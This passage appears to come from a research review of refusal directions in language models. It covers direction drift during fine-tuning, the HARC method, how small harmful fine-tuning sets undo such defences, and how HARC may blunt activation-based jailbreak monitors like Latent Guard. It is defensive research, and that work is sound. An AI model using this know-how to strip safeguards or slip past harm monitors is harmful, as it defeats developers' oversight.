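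A fixed direction can go out of date. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that the refusal direction drifted even in ordinary fine-tuning, fastest at the start and strongly in the deeper layers. They added a penalty for changes in each activation's projection onto the original direction. A mild penalty preserved more of the models' safety without hurting learning, but a strong one interfered with it. An old direction can still be useful after the model changes, however. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) applied a base model's refusal direction to a version fine-tuned on medical data, and one attack's success rate fell from 31% to 4%.

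HARC includes no comparison with fixed directions, and Chua and colleagues don't report how far their directions moved. Later training can also undo HARC. Training on about 160 harmful examples returned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to its original behaviour, compared with about 400 for circuit breakers. Even DPO on safety preferences after HARC raised Qwen's attack score from 0.133 to 0.260, although it lowered Llama's.

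HARC moved the harmfulness and refusal directions closer together in the layers it trained and in those after them, as intended. But this could weaken a monitor such as Latent Guard, which catches jailbreaks because its harm reading can stay high when refusal fails. If the two readings move together, the harm reading may show little more than whether the model is about to refuse. To monitor harm, a developer could use earlier layers, which changed much less, or run the original model alongside the trained one.
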